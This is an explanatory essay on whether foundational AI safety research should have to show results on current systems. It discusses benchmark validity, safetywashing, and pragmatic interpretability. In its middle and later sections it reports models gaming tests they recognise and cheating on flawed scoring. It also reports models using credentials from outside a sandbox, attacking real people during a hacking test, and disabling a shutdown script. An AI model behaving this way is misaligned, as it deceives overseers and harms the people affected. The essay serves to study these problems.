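# Should foundational AI safety research have to show results on current systems?

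## The question and the terms it uses

AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want without causing serious harm. Some of it concerns current systems, but some is aimed at much more capable systems that nobody has built yet, and this work often produces theorems, definitions and explanations rather than better models. Reviewers, funders and laboratories have to decide which research to support, and they often ask whether it measurably improves existing systems. Safety researchers disagree about whether it is fair to demand this of foundational work.

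*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, a November 2026 paper by Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, makes the decision concrete. It studies a proposed method for training AI on questions that people cannot answer unaided, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person judges the argument. Earlier analyses mostly assumed that the debaters know how the judge rules. Lechner and colleagues drop that assumption, so their debaters meet one question after another and have to learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts alone. They prove that in some cases opposing debaters cannot learn at all, while cooperating debaters learn after a constant number of mistakes. They also consider a judge who sometimes errs. For any constant *d* above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes *d* mistakes if the judge is perfect, but on which *k* wrong verdicts can force every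 learner to make a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, *k* wrong labels lead to about *k* mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly.

If laboratories come to train powerful AI through debate, this is a warning about human error, not a measurement on any existing model. Suppose a reviewer receives a paper of this kind, with a correct proof and no experiment. Should the reviewer accept it, ask for a demonstration on a current language model, or reject it? NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine learning conferences, lets authors submit papers under the heading "Theory", which "shouldn't be penalized for lacking experiments". Its reviewers check the proofs and consider whether the assumptions are appropriate. This rule doesn't apply to a grant officer or research director who reads the same paper.

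### Basic terms

Current systems are the AI models in use today or close to release. Most are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, or agents, which use such models to carry out multi-step tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models or methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, which specifies what the model must predict; a standard dataset, split into training and evaluation portions; a metric; and a public leaderboard. In the MNIST benchmark, for example, the model must recognise handwritten digits, and its score is the share of evaluation images it labels correctly.

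Foundational research is work on basic theory, concepts or mechanisms that researchers expect to be useful in later systems. Its boundary with applied work is not sharp. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five separate objectives and weights them so that deference to people always outweighs success at the task. Nayebi proves that, in a simplified one-round game, such an agent always waits for a person's approval before it acts. The proof is about an idealised agent, but Nayebi also offers the work as guidance for people who build today's assistants. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) is further from practice. Its three theorems suggest that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button.

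The later systems foundational researchers have in mind are usually transformative AI, which could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI may or may not belong to the present paradigm. A paradigm is a family of AI methods that share a basic design and way of training. The field has changed paradigms before, moving from hand-written logical rules to methods that learn from data, and later to large neural networks.

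A performance gate is a rule under which research gets funding, publication or continued support only if it shows a measurable gain on existing AI systems. A funder who counts a benchmark gain in a project's favour but also supports projects without one is not applying a gate. A reviewer who asks for some kind of experiment is not applying one either, because an experiment on a small network built for the purpose could satisfy the request without improving any system in use.

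### The two fields at the centre of the dispute

Most of the disagreement concerns mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, which stand in very different relations to current systems.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. A network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, using numbers set by an automatic training process rather than by hand. Researchers record the activity inside a trained network, look for patterns that correspond to a concept or a step of reasoning, and then alter those patterns to see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits the activity into many rarely active components, in the hope that each has a clear meaning. Researchers can run many experiments on current systems, but practical benefits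 are harder to achieve, because a researcher can correctly explain how a model does something without making it safer or more useful. Supporters expect the benefits to come later, for instance when people need to check whether a highly capable model is deceiving them.

Agent foundations is mathematical research on ideal reasoning and decision-making. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) uses the longer name in its title and traces the agenda to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers proposed it and did most of the work. Standard models of a rational agent make convenient assumptions, such as that the agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs, or that it affects the world only through well-defined outputs. A real machine has limited time to think and is part of the world it reasons about. Agent foundations researchers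 try to rebuild the theory without these assumptions. Their results include logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, and theorems about when programs that can inspect each other's code will cooperate.

Rice and Manheim found four accounts of how foundational research would make AI safer, not always clearly separated, among its proponents and critics. The most modest is that the research helps explain some possible failures, such as flawed decision procedures. Several people at MIRI argue for a second, which they call deconfusion. They say nobody will be able to align a powerful AI without a clearer understanding of agency, just as nobody could have sent a rocket to the Moon without calculus and Newtonian physics. A more ambitious hope is for a theory exact enough to build one safe agent from the ground up. The most ambitious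 is for a theory that predicts the behaviour of any agent, including a neural network whose reasoning nobody can follow. Only this last theory would have to work on current models, and even it might bring no demonstrable gain until it was nearly complete.

### Evidence, requirement and sufficiency

People who argue about foundational AI safety research often conflate three claims. The first is that good performance on current systems is evidence of value, so a project with a measurable gain is more likely to matter later than one without. The second, which is stronger, is that a project must perform well on current systems to deserve support. The third is that good performance is enough, so any project with a gain deserves support.

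An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference between treating a gain on current systems as evidence and requiring one. Suppose that 30% of the projects that will matter for later systems show a gain today, compared with 10% of the projects that will not. A gain is then good evidence, since it triples the odds that a project matters, but a performance gate would still reject 70% of the projects that matter. The absence of a gain is only weak evidence against a project, since it multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Anyone who accepts gains as evidence must also count a missing gain against a project, but how much it should count is an empirical question that depends on how often valuable work shows an early gain.

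Few people defend the claim that a gain is enough, so the dispute is mainly about whether one should be required. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research that draws on 45 interviews, Koch and Peterson (2024) describe top benchmark scores as necessary but not sufficient for publication at the main conferences. Critics of benchmarks often grant that scores are informative. In *Position*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) write that they do not regard benchmarking as a mistake. They object to letting one dominant criterion decide which ideas survive.

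### Where the requirement operates

In peer review, the pressure to show results comes from habit. Church and Hestness (2019) observe in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that reviewers in computational linguistics tend to grade papers more on numbers than on insight. Koch and Peterson recount that DARPA, the US military research agency, once planned to give a grant to whichever team's program scored highest. The funder Open Philanthropy had to judge MIRI's work without such scores in 2016. Results can also affect which projects a laboratory continues. A Google DeepMind team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders after they did worse than simpler tools on a practical task.

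The same reasoning can also affect, less visibly, judgements about what is safe to publish. A researcher who worries about speeding up dangerous AI may take a result's failure to improve current systems as a sign that it is harmless. MIRI did not accept that inference. It kept research secret partly because it thought its theory might advance AI capabilities.

Written rules at the conferences now lean against requiring results on current systems. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, tells reviewers that a valuable contribution does not necessarily need state-of-the-art results. In 2026 NeurIPS added a contribution type for highly novel ideas whose scope exceeds what one paper can validate. NeurIPS (2026) cites as a model a 2017 paper on capsule networks, then a new kind of neural network. The paper reported promising results on a range of tasks derived from MNIST and did not try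 to explore everything the networks could do. Such rules bind reviewers only at the conferences that adopt them, and their existence suggests that some reviewers judge papers differently.

### How scores became the standard

The habit has good reasons behind it. From the 1960s to the 1980s, DARPA gave leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions, starting with $2.2 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1963. According to Koch and Peterson, rival schools then demonstrated their programs on small problems they chose themselves, such as puzzles and simulated worlds of toy blocks, and success there rarely carried over to harder problems. They also report that some programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the work and judged it partly by how confident or nervous the speakers seemed. When the promised advances did not arrive, most of the funding ended.

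In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed a speech recognition competition. Each team's program would transcribe recordings it had never processed, the program with the most correct words would win, and every team would have to share its methods. Charles Wayne, also of DARPA, organised the first contest in 1987. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* set out the rules for testing with recorded speech from a shared collection and with live speakers. A statistical program from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. The next year, with five more teams, the statistical approach won decisively. Word accuracy was a crude measure because it ignored which words mattered to the sentence, but it settled the argument between the two approaches, which years of theoretical debate had not.

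This arrangement became the Common Task Framework, which consists of a shared task, shared data, and a common score on examples withheld from training. Because everyone faced the same test, a difference in score pointed to a difference in method rather than an easier problem. The framework also made reputation matter somewhat less. Church and Hestness recall that reviewers in computational linguistics used to favour papers from their own school, whereas in information retrieval, which had long used shared tasks, papers with good numbers earned high marks whatever their school. According to a talk abstract from AAAS (2011), DARPA's scheme began as a guard against fraud and turned out to lower the barriers to entry and speed up communication among scientists. Evaluation sections were unusual in computational linguistics papers in the early 1990s, but within ten years it was unusual to leave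 one out.

The most famous benchmark result came in 2012 on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The error rate of a neural network named AlexNet was more than ten percentage points lower than its competitors'. Koch and Peterson point out that its design closely resembled a network from 1989. The main novelty was that its makers trained it on graphics cards, which let them make it far larger. Many researchers had looked down on neural networks until then. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that changing their minds took a striking result on a benchmark everyone understood, and that without one it might have taken many more years.

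That is a strong case for scores as evidence. After 2012, they became closer to a requirement. Publication on neural networks grew rapidly, research on competing approaches stagnated, and the safest course for a career was to improve slightly on the current best score. Koch and Peterson probably overstate the change when they call top scores "necessary" for publication, since Church and Hestness wrote in 2019 that NeurIPS had been mostly theoretical not many years earlier, but the field clearly moved toward requiring them.

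Safety also differs from speech recognition and image labelling because a transcript or label is right or wrong no matter who scores it. As Lotfi and colleagues argue, people have to deliberate to work out the criteria for whether a system is safe or aligned. Nobody has yet established that benchmark scores track real progress in safety and alignment, as they did for speech and images.

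## What would make the requirement valid

A performance gate is a kind of test that sorts research into work that deserves support and work that does not. Research on the tests that schools and employers use to sort people provides two standards for judging a gate.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Long, convoluted questions reduce the construct validity of a mathematics exam, because the marks then partly reflect how well students read. Predictive validity is the degree to which a test's results predict the later outcome that matters. An entrance exam has predictive validity if applicants with higher marks later do better in their degrees. A test can have one kind of validity without the other. A vocabulary test might predict law school grades without measuring legal reasoning, and an exact measurement of how fast a six-year-old runs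 may be a poor predictor of the same person's speed at twenty-five.

Foundational safety research should be judged by whether it helps make later, far more capable systems safe. The gate therefore needs predictive validity, which nobody can measure directly because those systems don't exist yet. Its supporters instead have to assume that a better score on a safety benchmark reflects a real improvement in the safety of current systems, and that research that makes current systems safer is more likely to help with later ones. Researchers can already check the first assumption, which concerns construct validity. If it fails, the gate might still predict well, as the vocabulary test does, but its supporters would need another reason to think so.

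### Two kinds of error

Requiring results on current systems can lead to rejecting research that would have mattered (a false rejection) or accepting research that does not matter for later systems (a false acceptance). An example with invented numbers shows that how much damage these errors do depends on the budget and on how value is spread across projects.

Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, 10 of which would matter for later systems. The requirement lets through 7 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90.

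| | Would matter | Would not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the gate | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Fails the gate | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Of the 25 proposals that pass, 7 matter, which is 28%, compared with 10% of the original pile. If the funder has money for only 25 projects, this is a great help. The gate finds 7 projects that matter, whereas choosing 25 at random would find 2.5 on average. The three false rejections are a loss, but with this budget the funder has to turn down 75 proposals whatever the method. (Chance is a low bar, of course. The gate should also do better than whatever the funder would otherwise use, such as experts who read the proposals.)

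If the funder could instead afford all 100 proposals, the gate's only benefit would be the money saved on the 75 it rejects. Let *C* be the cost of a project and *V* the value of a project that matters, in the same units. Funding everything yields 10*V* − 100*C*, and funding only what passes yields 7*V* − 25*C*. The gate is better when 75*C* is greater than 3*V*, which means a project that matters is worth less than 25 times what a project costs. Someone who thinks a successful project could help avert a catastrophe will value it far more than that, so for them a gate makes sense only when money or researchers are scarce.

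All of this assumes that projects that matter pass more often than the rest. Suppose instead that 70% of both groups pass. Then 7 of the 10 proposals that matter get through, along with 63 of the 90 irrelevant ones, so the share that matter is still 10%. A funder who picks 25 of those 70 will again find 2.5 that matter on average, even though every applicant had to produce a benchmark result. This could happen, at least roughly, if any competent team can raise a safety score by making a model more capable in general.

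The example also treats the ten important projects as equally valuable. Suppose instead that the pass rates stay the same, but each of the 7 projects that pass is worth 1 unit and each of the 3 that fail is worth 20. The ten are then worth 67 units in total, and the gate secures 7 units. Choosing 25 proposals at random would secure a quarter of the total on average, or nearly 17 units, even though it would find fewer important projects. With these pass rates, random choice secures more value on average whenever each important project that fails is worth more than seven times as much as each one that passes.

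Whether the requirement is worth having depends on both its success rate and whether the projects it wrongly rejects are unusually important. Some critics of benchmarks believe they are, based on the historical claim that major advances often start out with no results to show. Nobody knows the real pass rates, but there is good evidence on how easily work can raise a safety score without making anything safer.

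### Whether safety scores measure safety

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. Their title is their word for passing off an improvement in capability as progress on safety. They started with 12 capability benchmarks, which cover things like school mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and collected the scores of 27 base models and 26 chat models. (A base model has only learned from text, while a chat model has had further training to follow instructions and converse.)

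They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread, and put them in a table, *B*, with a row for each model. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of benchmarks that varies most across the models. If PC₁ is the list of weights, model *i*'s capability score is (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ, the weighted sum of its rescaled scores. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models.

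The last step was to rank the models by capability score, rank them again by their score on a safety benchmark, and compare the two orders. The measure they used, Spearman's correlation, is 100% if the orders are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and around zero if they are unrelated. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% among themselves. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

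| Benchmark | What it is meant to test or support | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising AI on tasks that are hard for people to check | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answering in ways that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
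| GCG | Resisting automatically generated prompts that unlock harmful answers | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that is useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks examined closely tracked capability. Almost any project that made models more capable would meet a requirement to show a gain on one of these benchmarks.

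Measures of calibration show how this can happen. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, on which lower is better. For the simple case of a model's confidence in its own answers, the Brier score is the sum of two parts: the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and a term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. A model that always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that always reports 80% confidence and is right 95% of the time is worse calibrated, but its Brier score is much better, at 0.15² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.07. Among the chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between Brier scores and accuracy. The correlation was 20.1% for a measure that keeps only the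 first part.

A high correlation with capabilities doesn't prove that a benchmark measures the wrong thing, since more capable models may really hold fewer misconceptions. But then the property will probably improve without any safety research, and a project that improves it today may make little difference to later systems. Letting such a project through the gate is still a false acceptance. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good either, since a badly designed test might be unrelated to everything.

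A careful reviewer could avoid part of the problem by asking researchers to compare the same model with and without their method. The Brier score may then be a fair measure of calibration. Ren and colleagues reply that such rules have been weak in practice. For instance, early research on image recognition in poor conditions used measures that controlled for general ability, but later work moved away from them.

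A reader raised a more basic objection in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), adamk, Ren and colleagues' summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong. More capable models tend to be newer, and their makers have probably put more safety work into them, so the correlation could reflect that work rather than anything about the benchmark. One of the paper's co-authors, adamk, agreed that the correlations do not show a causal link and may not persist in later models, but defended them as a starting point for working out which problems will remain as models improve.

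The results for base models answer part of the objection. These models have not had the extra training in which developers do much of their safety work, so safety work on newer chat models can't easily explain why the correlation was still 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench. The objection is stronger as a warning that the correlations may change. In the 2024 data, sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, but in June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. A reviewer who relied on the 2024 correlations to decide which benchmarks to trust would need to keep recalculating them.

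Even a benchmark independent of capability may cover only a small part of safety. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classified them by the kind of risk they test for. It found that 170 test for risks researchers already understand, using triggers chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of prompts known to elicit harmful answers. Another 33 test for new versions of familiar problems. Five cover problems well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety issues, and only two are designed to find risks nobody has anticipated.

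That distribution is a serious problem for requiring foundational research to show results on current systems. Much of this research concerns failures that may appear only in more capable systems, and there are almost no benchmarks on which such a project could show a gain. The requirement would exclude these projects for lack of a suitable test, whatever their merits.

Yu and colleagues also found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks score models mainly or entirely by how often they pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Safety engineers usually treat risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A pass rate leaves out severity, and it is a poor measure of likelihood because the share of dangerous prompts in a benchmark has no fixed relation to their share in ordinary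 use. Yu and colleagues calculate that two systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in the risk they pose once deployed. A method that halves the failure rate on such a benchmark may therefore have prevented half of the harm or hardly any.

### Models that recognise the test

A safety score is also misleading if the model behaves well because it has noticed that it is being tested. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report published with that model in 2025. One test put the model in 100 invented situations where it could do something wrong. In one, company emails revealed that the model had been passing confidential techniques to students, that a compliance scan was coming, and that the model could delete the evidence without leaving a record. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the situations and Sonnet 4.5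 in none, but over 80% of the time Sonnet 4.5 also remarked that the situation looked like a test.

Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether the good behaviour depended on this recognition. They identified several patterns in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent being in a test, some with sparse autoencoders and others by comparing activity on pairs of short texts, such as one about an AI undergoing testing and one about an AI talking to a user. They then suppressed one pattern at a time and ran the 100 situations again. Each time, the model mentioned tests less often. With some patterns suppressed, it also began to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of situations. For most patterns, the rate was between 1% and 5%, or stayed at zero. When the researchers disturbed the model with ten random patterns instead, it never misbehaved, which suggests that the misbehaviour was not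 simply a result of damaging the model.

Going by the worst of these figures, most of the improvement from 11% to zero depended on recognising the test, though the more typical figures suggest that at least half of it was real. Other results in the system card also suggest that the improvement was only partly real. In a test about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 rarely mentioned being tested, and its misbehaviour stayed at zero when the researchers suppressed the same kind of pattern. A version from partway through training was more sensitive to this suppression, and sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 had. Anthropic concluded that training had improved the model's behaviour, but that test recognition probably accounted for some of the measured improvement. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that recognition partly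 explained the low rates of deception it found.

Suppressing a pattern may not completely remove the model's recognition of the test, so the true rate of misbehaviour could be higher than the experiment found. The rate could also be lower, because suppression may interfere with the model's ability to think about right and wrong. Either way, the original score of zero could not show how much the model's conduct had improved. A training method that only made models better at spotting tests could have achieved the same perfect score, and a gate that relied on this benchmark would have passed it.

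The problem has grown since then. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used an AI judge and tools for reading the model's internal activity to look for cases in which treating the situation as a test had shaped a real choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this happened in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audit, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how, or how much, this changed the model's behaviour. These figures may be too low, because Anthropic has acknowledged that its models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

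The effect on behaviour seems to differ a great deal between models. Anthropic described it as modest in Sonnet 5, but a small experiment suggests it is larger in Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that it could complete by cheating, then repeated the task with an opening line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference, with a cheating rate of 57% without it and 53% with it.

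peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a set of environments built to tempt models into cheating. It cheated about 10% of the time on average, roughly a third as often as Opus 5.5, the next best model. On an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its scoring, however, it exploited the flaw, and peralice's impression was that in general it lies and takes advantage of weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. This was a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a threefold improvement on a benchmark for honesty went with little or no improvement in honesty elsewhere.

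Test recognition undermines good results more than bad ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in July 2026 at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. During a test of its hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a safety failure even when the model believes that the situation is simulated. A performance gate, however, requires an improved score, which is the kind of evidence that test recognition makes unreliable.

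### Validation for capability and for safety

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the problem with safety scores is not limited to faults in particular benchmarks. Decades of use have validated capability benchmarks, but safety benchmarks have had no comparable validation, partly because people have not agreed on the criteria. They cite conflicting definitions of alignment and a proof that some reasonable fairness criteria cannot all be met at once. A field that adopts a benchmark before settling such questions may make fast progress toward whichever definition happened to catch on.

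This is persuasive for fairness and for alignment in its broadest sense, but it overstates the case for safety as a whole. Anthropic tested its recent models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. People had to decide that a model should stay inside, but hardly anyone disputes that, and whether it did so is a matter of fact. Whether a model deleted the evidence against it, or whether its stated confidence matched its accuracy, is also a matter of fact. Lotfi and colleagues could reply that someone still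 chose which properties count, but that is also true of speech recognition, where word accuracy became an accepted measure even though it didn't account for which words mattered.

Agreement on the criteria doesn't validate a test. Even if everyone agrees that Sonnet 4.5 should not delete evidence, the benchmark could not show how often it would do so outside a test. To validate such a score, researchers would have to compare it with how models behave in real use. This may be possible, since Mythos 5 had the worst result of the five Claude models in the sandbox comparison and also attacked real people in July 2026. But one match is weak evidence, especially as Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies. In speech recognition, anyone could compare a transcript with the recording within minutes. Serious safety failures are rarer than transcription errors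 and often hidden, and for transformative AI there is no record to compare with.

Lotfi and colleagues also consider the objection that safety needs more rigorous measurement, because training on human feedback succeeded only when researchers could evaluate it. They agree that the field needs metrics, but argue that metrics shouldn't be the deciding criterion until someone has shown that they track the real goal. They add that if their view is wrong, the field loses some efficiency, but if it is right, the field may be filtering out the work it most needs.

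The invented example casts doubt on this last argument. With money for only 25 projects, a funder who replaced a working gate with a random choice would fund 2.5 important projects instead of 7, a large loss for a field with few researchers. Lotfi and colleagues propose a milder change that uses several standards of evaluation side by side and some random selection among submissions that meet a basic threshold of quality, so the loss could be much smaller. But it would be small only if the other standards can also identify research that matters, so they need validating as much as benchmark scores do.

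## The case for requiring results on current systems

Without a performance gate, someone has to judge which research is promising, and the best argument for the gate is that this judgement is unreliable. The argument has four premises:

1. Researchers easily convince themselves that they are making progress when they are not.
2. Only tests whose outcome they don't control can reliably correct them.
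3. Researchers can run such tests only on current systems, because later ones don't exist yet.
4. Powerful AI may arrive soon, so the field can't afford to spend years going in the wrong direction.

Supporters conclude that safety research should show a result on current systems, but their premises don't settle what counts as a result. A researcher who correctly predicts how a model will behave has passed an empirical test, even if the model gets no better. A requirement to improve performance would still reject that work, so anyone who wants that requirement needs a further reason for it. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has worked out the argument in detail and applied it to its own research, and its rules show how much the definition of a result matters.

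### Google DeepMind's change of course

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to aim at reverse-engineering neural networks, or working out in near-complete detail how they turn inputs into outputs. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had dropped this aim. Progress had disappointed the team, and newer models had begun to do things worth studying directly, such as exploiting flaws in their scoring. The team said it would now choose problems whose solution would make a good outcome more likely when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work.

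Under the new approach, a project has a "North Star", an intermediate goal that matters for future AI, such as stopping models from acting differently when they recognise a test. Since researchers can't try this on future models, they pick a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that gives empirical feedback and tracks progress toward the goal. In this case, they could take a current model that behaves better in tests and try to remove the difference, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. A proxy task is good only if success would persuade the researchers that they were closer to the North Star. The team warns that optimising a proxy too hard can mislead researchers. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions might score perfectly and still miss strategic deception.

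Some projects have a proxy task from the start. In one, students working with the team trained a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and had to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. After several methods failed, they succeeded by removing the directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the unwanted concepts.

Other projects begin with curiosity. Researchers pick a setting where they expect to find something useful, explore it freely for a fixed period, and then look for a proxy task to validate what they found. The team aims for a good sign within two weeks. It recommends a single, time-limited extension if researchers want to continue without a proxy task. In reply to objections, it describes the rule more loosely, as a check after two weeks that should lead to a conscious decision, and it accepts that some research,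 such as designing new kinds of network, needs longer.

The team also wants researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt and reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The team's own study of shutdown resistance needed only these two. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, solve maths problems at a computer's command line. They told it that the computer would shut it down if it asked for the next problem before finishing them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown.

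This looked like self-preservation, but the chain of thought suggested that the model was confused. It could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes put the problems first. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. They stopped there, without analysing the model's internal activity.

A model determined to survive would have had reason to resist the clearer instruction too, so the result is evidence against self-preservation. The evidence is not conclusive, since a model might comply because it recognises the test. The research group Palisade also found that some Codex models occasionally resist even with the clearer instruction. The method works only while models reason in words that people can follow.

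### How far this is a gate

These rules don't require a model to improve. Google DeepMind lets researchers choose a proxy task to fit what they have already found, and the task can simply test whether they understand something. One project compared a reasoning model, trained to think at length before it answers, with the base model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The researchers guessed that the base model could already do this but didn't reliably do it at the right time. They built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only occasionally prompted it to go back, and the hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The hybrid is a worse product than the reasoning model, but it was useful as a test of the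 researchers' explanation.

A test of understanding can make a model less safe. Suppose researchers claim that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. They can test this by removing the direction and checking whether the model answers such requests.

The rules are stricter for new methods. Researchers who propose one have to compare it with simpler alternatives, usually on a task relevant to safety, and there is little reason to use an elaborate method that does no better. This is close to a performance requirement, and it covers much of the field because the team thinks interpretability contributes to safety mostly through its methods. The team also wants to judge ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on tasks. It holds work on very small models to a higher standard because their quirks may not carry over to advanced models.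 When the available proxy tasks are very poor, it usually advises waiting for more capable models.

So the team requires some evidence from current systems in every project, but it requires better performance only from new methods. It wrote these rules for interpretability and did not say how they would apply to pure theory. If a funder extended them to theory, Lechner and colleagues' paper on debate might pass, since researchers could train two models to argue before a judge who sometimes errs and check whether the mistakes grow as the theorem predicts. It is harder to think of such a test for a theorem about an idealised agent.

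### What happened with sparse autoencoders

The team's main evidence for its approach is its own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which took up much of 2024. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, *x*. An SAE converts *x* into a much longer list, *f*, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*. If the rebuilt version is *x̂*, a simple SAE learns by minimising

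‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active components, and λ sets the balance between the two. Nothing in the formula ensures that a component has a clear meaning or is useful.

For months the team measured progress by how much error an SAE had for a given number of active components. Zero error would have been a great result but seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew what a smaller error implied about what an SAE could do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk the day after the announcement, Nanda said he had not learned much from the first half of 2024. Yet the team's measure came from real language models and was improving, so the work could have met a requirement to show any measurable improvement.

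In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tested SAEs in a different way. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to serve ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests. The usual tool is a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples to classify a request by a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*. An SAE probe uses only a few components of *f* instead. The researchers expected SAE probes to cope better with unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful components would be less likely to pick up accidental features of the training examples.

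The experiment used the model Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 unfamiliar examples from different sources. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Some harmless requests contained alarming text but asked only for an innocent task, such as counting its words. The unfamiliar examples used other jailbreaks and other innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

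| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on *x* | Nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests |
| SAE probe with one component | Could not fit even the training examples |
| SAE probe with about 20 components | Good on familiar kinds of request, distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| SAE probe after extra SAE training on conversations | Closed about half the gap to the linear probe |
| Linear probe on *x̂* | Significantly worse than on *x* for unfamiliar requests |

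The last result helps explain why reconstruction error was so uninformative. The SAE's reconstruction of *x* had lost information about harmful intent, and the error measures how much an SAE loses but not whether the lost part matters.

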